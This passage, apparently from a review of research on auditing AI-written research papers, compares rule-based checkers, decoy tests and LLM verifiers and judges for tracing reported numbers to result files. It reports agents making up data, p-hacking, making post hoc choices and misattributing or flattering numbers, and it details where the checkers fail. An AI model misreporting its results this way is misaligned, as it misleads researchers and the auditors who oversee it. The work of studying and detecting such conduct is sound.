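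Shah's talk at a research integrity conference in May 2026 made these findings sound more severe. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that both systems made up data and p-hacked, which it describes as running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome. The closest match in the paper for the made-up data is the undisclosed synthetic datasets. The evidence for p-hacking is the choice among five candidates, where the researchers did not observe a system repeating one experiment until it scored well.

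### A method's score and its program's score

Papers usually credit a score to a method, but the score comes from one particular program. Someone else who implements the method from the same description will write a different program and may get a different score. Ning and colleagues measured how much of a winning program's advantage carries over to new implementations of its idea.

The experiment used classification tasks on tabular data, with a standard classifier as the baseline. An agent received short descriptions of four possible improvements, such as stopping training earlier or removing uninformative columns. Each description specified the idea but left other programming choices open. In one version, the agent had four calls to a language model and at most two repairs per program. In the other, it had a longer session and could read and edit files.

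For each of 18 tasks, Ning and colleagues collected five programs per idea and scored them on one part of the data. They chose the idea with the highest average score and kept its highest-scoring program. They then compared this program with twelve new implementations of the same idea on data they had not used to choose it.

| Average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Few calls | Longer session |
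|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |
| Chosen program, on the other data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New implementations of the same idea, on the other data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A drop like the one from the first row to the second is expected when a program chosen for its validation score is tested on new data, although the programs in the second row also had more training data. The difference between the second and third rows is the advantage of keeping the selected code, which is 0.38 points with few calls (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points in longer sessions (0.05 to 1.12). A reader who wrote a new program from the description would, on average, get only a fraction of the gain.

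However, a few tasks account for most of this premium. The median task's premium is only 0.03 points with few calls and 0.02 in longer sessions. Without the most influential task, the averages fall to 0.20 and 0.14.

Failed programs also contribute to the premium. Ning and colleagues counted a program that crashed or ran out of time as a 10 percent loss relative to the baseline's accuracy, and a program that has already won a comparison is less likely to crash than a new one. When they restricted the analysis to programs that ran completely and that a language model judged faithful to the description, the premium fell to 0.29 and 0.33 points. In the longer sessions, the confidence interval then included zero, and removing one task left a premium of 0.01 points.

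In the study's four main tests, Ning and colleagues examined whether some ways of scoring lead an agent to choose worse ideas. They compared the best of three programs with the average of three, and a single program with the average of five. They found no clear difference, though the intervals are wide enough to hide a modest one. An agent that picks its ideas by their best scores might therefore choose well and still report gains that are too large.

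Repeating runs with different seeds would not have revealed much of this variation. Depending on the version and round of the experiment, 69 to 83 percent of the programs that ran completely had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Different programs for the same idea typically varied by about one point. So a paper can report an average over several seeds with almost no spread, even though a rewritten program would give a noticeably different result. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. In one typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25 and 87.5 percent on 160 test examples, a difference of only two examples between the best and the worst.

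### Small gains and noisy comparisons

Picking the best run matters most when the real improvement is small. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models have not seen. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best efforts of recent models achieved 15 percent of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

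The 15 percent is itself a best result, so a typical attempt presumably achieved less. Suppose the human technique improved a score by ten points and an agent's technique improved it by 1.5. With Run A's spread, reporting the best of ten runs would add 2.6 points, more than the agent's real gain.

Some agents measure random variation before they trust a difference in results. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for better ways to train a model and gave them an estimate of the random variation that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs mostly ranked near the top. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating the training with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics processors do not calculate exactly the same way each time.

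Several models then compared training methods on a shared seed, because results vary much less within one seed than between seeds, so small differences can be seen with little compute. But the same random choices can suit one method better than another, so the method that does best on one seed may not do best on average. A shared seed is useful for discarding weak candidates, while a claim about average performance still needs several seeds.

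### Slips or favourable selection

In the trial where agents worked on a research question for six days, one human reviewer found the methodological choices bizarre and wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the results, according to R&D World. A reviewer can suspect this from the paper but needs the records to establish it. The same is true of a misattributed number, since an agent may have copied the wrong line by accident or preferred the line with the better score.

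An agent may also make random copying errors but check disappointing numbers more closely than others. It will then correct the errors that make its method look bad and leave many of the flattering ones. The finished paper will favour the agent's method, even though the agent never chose a wrong number because it was flattering.

An auditor can test for a lean if the correct values are known. For each misattributed number, the auditor calculates

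difference = reported value − correct value

and reverses the sign where a lower value helps the proposed method. This applies to error rates of the method, for example, and to accuracies of the baseline. A positive difference then always favours the method. If the errors are random slips, the positive differences should be no more frequent and no larger than random copying from the same files would produce.

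The share of random slips that favour the method can differ from half. In the constructed example, 15 of the 18 wrong accuracies are higher than the correct 81.5, so a random slip would favour the method 83 percent of the time. The auditor therefore has to work out this rate separately for each number, using the entries that the agent could plausibly have confused with the correct one.

Whether a test rejects chance can depend on how often random slips are assumed to favour the method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 47 misattributed numbers. If the errors in a sample of that size were independent and random slips favoured the method half the time, 30 favourable errors would be enough to reject chance at the usual 5 percent level. If random slips favoured it 83 percent of the time, it would take 44. Several errors from one paper may also have a common cause, such as a single mislabelled file,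 so a real test would have to treat them as a group and would need more data.

Errors in the baseline's scores can help show whether careless copying explains the errors in the method's scores. Careless copying should sometimes raise the baseline's scores too. If the errors raise the method's scores and lower the baseline's, carelessness is a less convincing explanation. The comparison is imperfect because agents usually run more variants of their own method, which gives them more high scores to copy by mistake.

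The auditor would also need earlier drafts to tell deliberate choice from one-sided checking. If the cause is one-sided checking, the first draft should contain errors in both directions, and the unfavourable ones should disappear during revision. If the agent selects favourable values while writing, the errors should already be mostly favourable in the first draft.

The 47 wrong-source numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled would suit such a test. Luo and colleagues ran a related test on the choice of metric. They defined two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They reversed labels in selected parts of the test data to control which version would score higher, then recorded which version each system reported.

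Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order in its instructions. When the shape metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering. When the colour metric came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three. The shape metric was the more flattering in all three, but three runs are too few to show a preference for flattering results. The AI Scientist v2 never reported only the more flattering metric, though it often substituted measures of its own.

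Agent Laboratory had usually chosen its metrics during planning, before it had any results. When asked to choose four of 20 benchmarks, The AI Scientist v2 took 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group if the instructions listed the best previous score for each benchmark, and 18 percent if they did not. Agent Laboratory, given the same list, mostly chose the first four entries. An agent that copies results into a finished paper can also see the scores, so it could favor high ones, though how strongly may differ between systems.

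## A rule-based checker that compares the context as well as the value

An auditor has to find the misattributed numbers before testing whether they tend to be flattering. Value matching, the obvious method, misses them because it accepts any claim whose number appears somewhere in the result files, and misattributed numbers do appear there.

### Why finding the value proves little

A large project folder contains almost any short number. If n logged values fall at random between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one of them rounds to a given number with d decimal places is

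1 − (1 − 10^−d)^n

With 5,000 evenly spread logged values, a random three-decimal number matches at least one of them 99 percent of the time, and a four-decimal number does so 39 percent of the time. Chance matches can be more common in real folders, because values such as the 12,000 accuracies in the earlier example of a 300-run project would cluster in a narrow range.

Extra digits make it less likely that an invented number matches by accident. They don't protect against misattribution, because an agent that copies a value from the wrong line copies all its digits.

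Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested value matching against their hand labels. It accepted every traceable claim, but it also accepted 95 percent of the unsupported claims in a test half of the first labelling round and 87 percent in the second round. About 70 percent of the claims in the second round's papers were traceable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is traceable after it has passed is

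0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.87) ≈ 0.73

or 0.71 if value matching accepts 95 percent of unsupported claims. An auditor who was 70 percent confident in a number before the search should be 71 to 73 percent confident after it.

### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the number in the paper with the value in the files, and also compares the words around the number with the names attached to the value. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so the same folder always gives the same verdicts.

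The program starts with the paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to make the PDF. It inserts any included files, replaces macros with their contents (agents often use macros to insert computed values) and removes the bibliography. For each eligible number, it records the value, the number of decimal places, whether there is a percent sign, and the context. The context is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

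Next, the program indexes every number in the machine-written result files as an evidence entry with its context. For structured files, the context is the chain of names that leads to the value. For spreadsheets, it is the column header and the first fields of the row, and for logs, it is the whole line. The context also includes the file path.

The index leaves out code, notes and copies of the paper. An early version still included rendered text of the agents' own papers, so a number in a paper could be counted as evidence for itself. The researchers noticed this during the first labelling round and fixed it before drawing the second round's papers. The results on the first round's test half did not change.

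The program ignores lists of more than 20 numbers, spreadsheets of more than 200 rows and log lines with more than ten numbers. Papers rarely quote a single value from these sources, but it can happen. If an agent records its final accuracy only in the last row of a 500-row training table, the program will not use that value.

**Rounding.** A claim matches an entry if the entry's value rounds to the reported one:

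|λ × u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^−d

Here u is the entry's value, v is the claimed value and d is the number of decimal places in the claim. The factor λ is 1, but for percentages the checker also tries 100, because many programs save 81.5% as 0.815. A reported 81.5% therefore matches anything from 81.45 to 81.55 or from 0.8145 to 0.8155. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the same allowance of half a unit in the last reported decimal place.

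**Context score.** For each matching entry outside the bulk data, the program measures how many words the two contexts share:

s = |C ∩ E| ÷ √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

C is the set of content words around the claim, and E is the set of words in the entry's names, line and file path. The score s is the number of words in both sets, |C ∩ E|, divided by the number in at least one, |C ∪ E|. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Dividing by |C ∪ E| penalises long log lines that mention many different things. The claim's score, S, is the highest s among its matching entries.

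The main setting requires a score of at least 0.12, which is a low threshold. For example, if a claim has 18 context words and an entry has 12, two shared words are enough to pass, with a score of 2 ÷ √(18 × 12) ≈ 0.14.

**Decoys.** A folder full of similar names would give almost any number a good score. The program therefore repeats the whole procedure for up to ten altered copies of the claim, with the same words but a different value. The copies lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last decimal place above and below the claimed value. For 81.5 they run from 80.5 to 82.5 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 81.5 itself. Then

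p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) ÷ (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, the smallest possible p is 1/11, or 0.09. Without the ones added to the numerator and denominator, a number that outscored all its decoys would get a p of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, a 2016 paper on permutation tests, criticises software that returns zeros after checking only some of the possible comparisons. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the same formula is exact for randomly drawn comparisons under certain conditions. The checker's decoys lie at fixed distances from the claim, so its p is a rank among eleven candidates and does not give the probability that the claim is wrong.

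**Verdict.** The program gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1 |
| Untraced | no entry outside the bulk data matches the value |
| Unattributed | a value matches, but the score or the p-value fails |

One of the papers reports a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one is 0.87487, recorded as "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certifies the claim. The best match for the encoder result of 0.1000 is a training setting. It scores 0.11, just 0.01 below the threshold, and the program leaves the result unattributed. The annotators agreed with both verdicts.

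### How often a certificate is right

The checker certified 85 of the labelled claims, and the annotators had labelled 78 of those as traceable. Its precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) was 92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 84 to 97 percent. In the second round, the annotators had labelled 27 of the 29 certified claims as traceable. The researchers drew the papers for that round after finalising all the rules. The first round is also a fair test of the main setting, because the researchers chose that setting's two thresholds before labelling anything.

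Scoring the checker against these labels may slightly overstate its accuracy, because a plausible but wrong entry among the three shown to the annotators could have misled both them and the checker. The annotators had less reason to open other files if the first entry looked right.

The checker also passes a made-up accuracy if the agent's program saved it under the right name, and the annotators' labels have the same limitation.

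The checker is much weaker on recall, the share of traceable claims it certifies. Recall, weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, was 39 percent in the first round's test half and 34 percent in the second round. The checker certified only 23 percent of all numerical claims (its coverage). Certified claims make up a larger share of the labelled sample, 85 of 211, because the researchers oversampled them.

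Two looser settings drop the minimum score, and one of them also allows a single decoy to score as high as the claim. In the second round, they raised weighted recall to 51 and 55 percent and lowered weighted precision from 95 percent to 88 and 89 percent. They also accepted three to seven times as many deliberately wrong values.

### What the context score and the decoys each contribute

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the checker on all 211 labelled claims and on the 1,351 altered numbers from their test for chance matches.

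| Version | Certified | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Value and context score | 103 | 95 | 92% | 60% | 18.9% |
| Value and decoy test | 120 | 104 | 87% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Value, context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 49% | 1.3% |

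The context score is the main protection against misattribution, cutting the number of unsupported claims accepted from 48 to eight. Adding the decoy test removes only one more and also rejects 17 traceable claims, so an auditor who worries only about misattributed numbers could leave it out. The decoy test helps more with altered values, reducing their acceptance rate from 18.9 to 1.3 percent (last column). Altered values resemble invented ones, and the labelled sample contains few invented values.

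The acceptance rate for altered values is therefore a poor estimate of the checker's error rate on real papers. The full version accepted 1.3 percent of altered values but 13 percent of the unsupported claims (seven of 53). Biochemists use decoys in a similar way when they identify proteins from mass spectra. They search a database that mixes real sequences with reversed or shuffled ones, and use the false hits on the decoys to estimate the false hits on the real sequences. *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* states an assumption of this method, that "target and decoy false positives are equally likely." The equivalent assumption fails here because an altered value matches an entry only by chance, while a misattributed one already has an entry, often with a name that suits the sentence.

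The researchers also tried replacing the word count with a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They used a small general-purpose embedding model and compared the methods on 129 labelled claims that had not been used for tuning.

| Method | Certified | Of these, traceable | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with decoy test | 57 | 51 | 54% |
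| Embedding without decoy test | 21 | 20 | 21% |
| Embedding with decoy test | 54 | 40 | 43% |

The embedding works badly because the meaning of a name like "rel_l2_std" depends on its last three letters. A model trained on ordinary sentences probably produces similar embeddings for that name and "rel_l2_mean", but a program that compares exact words treats them as different.

### Why "not certified" does not mean false

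In the second round, the annotators could trace 19 of the 31 claims that the checker had not certified, or 57 percent after weighting. In the first round, they could trace 61 of 95, or 72 percent after weighting.

Suppose a paper has 100 numerical claims and the checker performs as it did in the second round. It certifies 23 claims, of which about 22 are traceable. If the auditor treated the other 77 as errors, they would be wrong about roughly 44 of them. A missing certificate lowers the probability that a claim is traceable from around 70 to 57 percent, which is only a reason to check the claim.

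The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed in the half of the first round they used for tuning. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry and scored it above every decoy, but the score was slightly too low. Most of these claims were in sentences with several numbers, where many of the context words describe other numbers. In six cases, nearby decoys scored just as well as the claim, as happens when an agent saves a dense grid of similar results under similar names.

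In the remaining 18 cases, a different entry with the same value scored highest, so the claim failed the decoy test. That entry was usually a log line or had a generic name. Two other scoring formulas did no better. These misses have more to do with how the agent named its results and wrote its sentences than with whether the numbers were right.

### Results for 99 submissions

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the whole benchmark. Besides the 16 folders that were too large to store, 15 exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, two failed for other reasons and three contained no eligible numbers. The remaining 99 papers contain 14,577 numbers. The percentages are averages over each agent's papers.

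| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers | Certified | Value in no result file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 113 | 76% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 729 | 63% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1,950 | 17% | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 1,746 | 17% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 1,206 | 14% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 3,301 | 12% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 1,820 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 1,563 | 8% | 4.3% |
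| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 2,149 | 8% | 3.2% |

The two OpenAI agents are far ahead of the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, not to how easily the checker can read their files. They argue that the checker's recall is the same for different agents, since it certified 50 percent of the labelled traceable claims from GPT-5.6 Sol and 49 percent of those from the other agents.

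This argument doesn't hold up. The share of claims that the checker certifies is

certified share = recall × traceable share ÷ precision

With a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 92 percent, the checker could certify at most 54 percent of the numbers, even if every one were traceable. It certifies 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so it must find more than half of their traceable numbers unless its certificates are much less reliable for them.

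The recalls are probably equal because of the sampling. The researchers aimed to draw about 40 percent of each paper's labelled numbers from the certified group, whatever the group's size. This makes certified claims too rare in the sample for an agent with many of them and too common for an agent with few, which makes the two recalls more similar.

Some of the gap therefore reflects how well the checker can match an agent's wording to its file names, and the labels suggest this part is large. Seven of the eight papers in the second round came from agents with certified shares of 17 percent or less, yet an estimated 70 percent of the numbers in the eight papers were traceable. Neither the table nor one labeled paper per agent is enough to rank the agents by how many of their numbers are really traceable. The table also leaves out the largest projects, including 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15.

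The last column is no better as a measure of how many values were invented, because most invented values would match some entry by chance and agents fail to save some legitimate values.

Across the 99 papers, the certified share rises slightly with the LLM judge's integrity score. The rank correlation is 0.22, where 1 would mean both put the papers in the same order and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. The correlation with the judge's failure rate on questions about traceable numbers is somewhat stronger, at −0.32. It is reassuring that the two methods are related, but the correlations are too weak for either method to replace the other.

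### The constructed example

A claim from the invented classifier paper shows which kinds of misattribution the checker can catch: "Over five seeds our method reaches a mean test accuracy of X%, against 81.9% for the baseline." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the claim's context is just the five words method, mean, test, accuracy and seeds. Suppose also that the agent saved its results under paths such as A/method/test/accuracy/mean, where the first letter stands for the batch of runs.

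The path of run A's mean has five words, counting the letter. Four of them also occur in the claim, and the combined set has six words, so the score is 4 ÷ √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.73. The path of the best seed ends in "seed3", which does not match "seeds". It shares three words with the claim, and the combined set has seven, so the score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 5) ≈ 0.51. The validation mean also shares three words and gets the same score.

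| X in the paper | Matching entry | Score | Decoys that score at least as high | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.5 (correct) | A/method/test/accuracy/mean | 0.73 | none | 1/11 | certified |
| 82.6 (other learning rate) | B/method/test/accuracy/mean | 0.73 | none | 1/11 | certified |
| 83.7 (code before the bug fix) | C/method/test/accuracy/mean | 0.73 | none | 1/11 | certified |
| 84.3 (best seed) | A/method/test/accuracy/seed3 | 0.51 | 83.5 and 83.7 | 3/11 | unattributed |
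| 83.0 (validation mean) | A/method/validation/accuracy/mean | 0.51 | 82.0 and 82.6 | 3/11 | unattributed |

The checker accepts the correct number, but it also accepts the results from the wrong configuration and the old code. It can't distinguish the three because their paths differ only in a letter, and it has no information about what that letter stands for.

The checker withholds a certificate from the best seed and the validation mean, but partly by luck. Both score far above 0.12, so only the decoy test rules them out, and it does so because Runs B and C happen to have suitable results within one point. If the folder contained only Run A, no decoy would score as high as either number, and the checker would certify both.

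Adding one word to the context can also make the correct number lose its certificate. The sentence mentions the baseline, so the real checker would include "baseline" in the context, bringing it to six words. Suppose the baseline's 81.9 is saved as A/baseline/test/accuracy/mean. That entry then scores 0.62, the same as Run A's mean, and 81.9 is one of the decoys for 81.5. The correct number, 81.5, now has a p of 2/11 and fails. The values 82.6 and 83.7 keep their certificates because neither has a decoy at 81.9.

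These results follow from the order of the algorithm's steps and were not measured on real papers. The checker searches by value first, then compares context only for the entries it finds. When the paper reports 82.6, the checker never reaches the entry with 81.5. It therefore misses a wrong configuration or code version if the file path doesn't include it.

Even a path that names it may not help. If the third batch were in a folder called "C before fix", the two extra words would lower its score from 0.73 to 0.63, which is still enough. Naming the right learning rate in the methods section would not help either, because the checker reads only the 160 characters around the number.

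### Searching for the described result first

The alternative is to find the entry that the sentence describes without looking at the reported value, and then compare the numbers. In the constructed example, the three test means match the sentence best, with a score of 0.73 each. A paper that reports 84.3 or 83.0 now fails, whether or not other results lie nearby, because none of the three has that value. If the folder contains only Run A, there is one best entry, and any X other than 81.5 is a mismatch.

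With all three batches present, this search cannot determine whether 81.5, 82.6 or 83.7 is correct, but it does show the auditor that all three results fit the sentence equally well. The value-first search shows only one entry and a certificate. The decoy test is a limited version of the same idea. It checks whether another result fits the sentence better, but only among ten nearby values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could be extended to compare each claim's best matching entry with the best entry of any value, though nobody appears to have tested this on agents' papers.

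Searching by context first can also cause errors, because the program may find the wrong entry and reject a correct number. Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, measured both kinds of error on 392 claims from newspaper articles, survey summaries and Wikipedia. Their program, AggChecker, turns the words around a number into possible database queries, runs them and checks whether the result rounds to the number in the text. For a statement that three lifetime bans in American football were for repeated substance abuse, it would count the indefinite suspensions in that category.

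One version chose the query by its words alone. Another also favoured queries whose results agreed with the text, on the assumption that most published claims are correct. The final version also used what the program had learned about the article's general subject.

| How the program chose the query | Erroneous claims it found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 93.8% | 13.3% |
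| Words and agreement with the claimed value | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| Words, agreement and subject of the article | 70.8% | 36.2% |

The version in the first row, which ignored the claimed value and used only words, found more errors, but it seems to have done so by flagging nearly every claim. If there were 48 erroneous claims in total, which fits the percentages, it raised a warning for about 340 of the 392 claims. Letting the value guide the search reduced the warnings to about 100 but missed 11 more errors. In those cases, some other query presumably happened to return the same wrong number. AggChecker evaluates tens of thousands of queries for a typical article, so such coincidences have many chances to occur.

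Matching words to the right data has become more accurate since then, at least for documents with a regular structure. Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, look for contradictions in Chinese financial reports, where the same figure can occur in several tables. They first find pairs of cells that describe the same fact, then check whether the values agree. Finding the pairs is the hard part, because an auditor's report in their data has 8,825 numbers on average, and for every pair that describes the same fact there are about 73,000 that don't.

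A small language model first discards most of the unlikely pairs. A larger one then examines the remaining pairs with every number in the tables replaced by a placeholder, because otherwise it might just look for equal values. With a seven-billion-parameter model, 87 to 93 percent of the pairs the system reported were correct, depending on the type of document, and it found 87 to 92 percent of the true pairs.

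Pang and colleagues succeeded with a trained embedding in the first stage, which suggests that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' baseline failed because it used a general-purpose model, not because embeddings are unsuitable. But Pang and colleagues' financial system was trained on hundreds of hand-annotated reports with standard headings. Research agents invent new file names for every project, and the work on agents' papers discussed here includes no comparable set of annotated folders. A context-first search of such folders would also have to choose among all entries. Even among entries with the right value, the rule-based checker ranked a wrong one highest for 18 of the 37 traceable claims it missed.

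If the search finds the right entry, it provides a correction as well as detecting the error. *Scrutinizer* (2020), another system for checking text against a database, suggests replacing the value in the text with the one its query returns. For a paper that reports the validation mean, the auditor would learn that 83.0 should be 81.5. A value-first search that ends in "unattributed" provides no correction.

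An agent can also make the search unnecessary by stating the source of each number. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing component links every sentence that contains a number to a line of the experiment log, and a program compares the number with that line. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the memory size of an 80-gigabyte graphics card, which the program treated as a result.

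The 98 percent pass rate shows that the numbers agree with the cited lines, but not that the lines describe what the sentences claim. A sentence that attributes Run B's 82.6 to another run passes if the agent cites Run B's line. The program also allows a difference of 5 percent, and all four wrong values in the constructed example are within 5 percent of Run A's mean of 81.5. A sentence that reports the best seed's 84.3 and cites the line with Run A's mean would therefore pass too.

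Some newer audits check the conditions before the value. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, a claim has to pass separate checks of its evidence before a program compares any numbers. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, instructs its auditing agent to settle what would count as success "before hunting for values". The agent must then confirm the dataset, split, model size and saved model version from the run's launch command and configuration file. It must do the same for the baseline, because a weakened or copied baseline makes the new method look better without improving it.

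Such an audit would reveal Run B's learning rate even if no file path mentioned it. But the auditor has to work out which settings the paper describes and recognise them in a configuration file, and a program that counts shared words can't do either.

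## Language models as checkers of numbers and judges of papers

A language model can read a methods section, open a configuration file and recognise the same learning rate in both. Auditors use such models as verifiers or as judges. An LLM verifier receives one numerical claim with a few possible sources and decides whether they support it. Auditors can run it on every number in a paper, but it has access to little of the project. An LLM judge inspects the whole submitted project and answers questions about it, though these questions usually cover only a few of the numbers.

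### One claim and three possible sources

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier on the claims their annotators had labelled. For each claim, the model received the annotators' written guide, the text around the number and the three best-matching evidence entries, and chose one of the annotators' four labels. It had no access to files, the human labels or the verdicts of the rule-based checker, which compares the words around a number with the names in the result files.

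The fairest comparison is on the 129 claims not used to tune the methods. The annotators had traced 94 of these and found the other 35 unsupported.

| Method | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% | 6 of 35 |
| LLM verifier | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% | 11 of 35 |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% | 1 of 35 |

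The verifier recognises nearly every traceable claim, and its approval is as reliable as the checker's. But it approves far more claims, so it also lets more errors through. Across all 211 labelled claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. All 19 were among the 47 misattributed numbers, so the verifier missed 40 percent of those. It rejected all six claims that the annotators had labelled "not found".

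A claim is much more likely to be unsupported if the verifier rejects it than if the checker fails to certify it. Of the 27 claims the verifier rejected, 24 were unsupported, compared with only 29 of the 72 that the checker left uncertified.

The two methods probably make different errors because the checker only counts shared words, whereas a language model reads the whole sentence. When a sentence contains several numbers, the model can work out which words belong to which number, so it recognises claims that score too low for the checker. But it may also accept an entry that fits only loosely, which the checker's fixed tests would more often reject. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not break down the verifier's 19 errors by cause.

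The verifier may have received too little evidence to avoid some of those errors. The checker's software selects entries by value, so the verifier normally receives only entries that contain the claimed number. In the constructed example, if a paper wrongly reported Run B's 82.6 percent, the verifier would receive Run B's entry, which has the right method, metric and split. It would not receive Run A's 81.5 percent or the configuration file with the other learning rate. Even a better model could not reject the claim on this evidence. The annotators could open more files, so the verifier's disagreements with them are not purely errors of judgement.

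The verifier should do better with the validation mean of 83.0 percent. The sentence is about test accuracy, but the entry's path contains the word "validation", so a model that reads both has a clear reason to reject the claim, whatever other results are in the folder.

### Using the verifier and the checker together

When both methods accept a claim, it is very likely to be traceable (51 of 52, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 90 to 100 percent). The verifier accepted all 51 of the checker's correct certificates and rejected five of its six wrong ones.

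Both methods accepted the same one of the 35 unsupported claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept about two, so this result doesn't mean that the methods are especially good at catching each other's mistakes. Both also work from entries that contain the claimed value, so they share a blind spot. The annotators started from the same entries, so the 98 percent precision may be too optimistic for numbers from an unstated configuration or an old code version.

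Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the verifier to choose which of the remaining claims a person should check. In the earlier example of a paper with 100 numerical claims, the checker leaves 77 uncertified, and about 33 of those are unsupported. If the verifier performs as it did on the uncertified claims in the test, it will flag about 25 of the 77, and 22 of those will be unsupported. The person then checks 25 claims instead of 77 but never sees 11 of the 33 unsupported ones.

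### Auditing whole projects with known faults

An auditor with access to the entire project could, in principle, find the entry that a verifier never sees. Luo and colleagues measured how much this access helps, using research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the two systems whose choice among candidate results they had also studied. For each of four faults, they collected 200 examples, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand.

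The four faults were choosing inappropriate benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they changed a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It received a description of the task, the finished paper and rules for detecting one fault, and had to answer yes or no and explain its answer. In the second condition, it also received the logs and code.

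| Fault | Correct answers, paper only | Correct answers, all files | Faults found, paper only | Faults found, all files | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
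| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50 percent correct answers, so the auditor performed close to chance when it had only the papers. For leakage, the study's design may have made the fault impossible to detect from the paper. Luo and colleagues describe changes to the code and logs but none to the paper, and an unchanged paper would contain no trace of the planted fault.

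Selection by test score is the fault most similar to misattribution, because the auditor has to compare the reported result with the other results in the logs. With the extra files, the auditor found twice as many cases but raised slightly more false alarms. It gave 140 correct answers out of 200 with the files and 107 without them. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value below 10^−7 that Luo and colleagues report for each of the four faults.

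The 74 percent accuracy also applies to a collection in which half the projects are faulty. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 projects select results by test score. At the measured rates, the auditor would find 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so almost four out of five warnings would be false. A newer model would probably make better use of the files. It could not do much better with the paper alone, because the paper often leaves out the necessary information.

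Newer models did well in a small test in *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well agents choose which experiments to run. Each experiment began as a written plan that fixed the method and the one number to report. A separate model wrote the program, and the study's software deleted any existing results and ran the program again on another machine. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 then audited the experiment, judging whether it had followed its plan and whether its evidence was valid.

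To test these auditors, Kanke had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, insert one known defect into a copy of each of ten experiments and rewrite the programmer's notes to omit the defect. A majority of the three auditors flagged eight of the ten altered copies and none of the ten originals.

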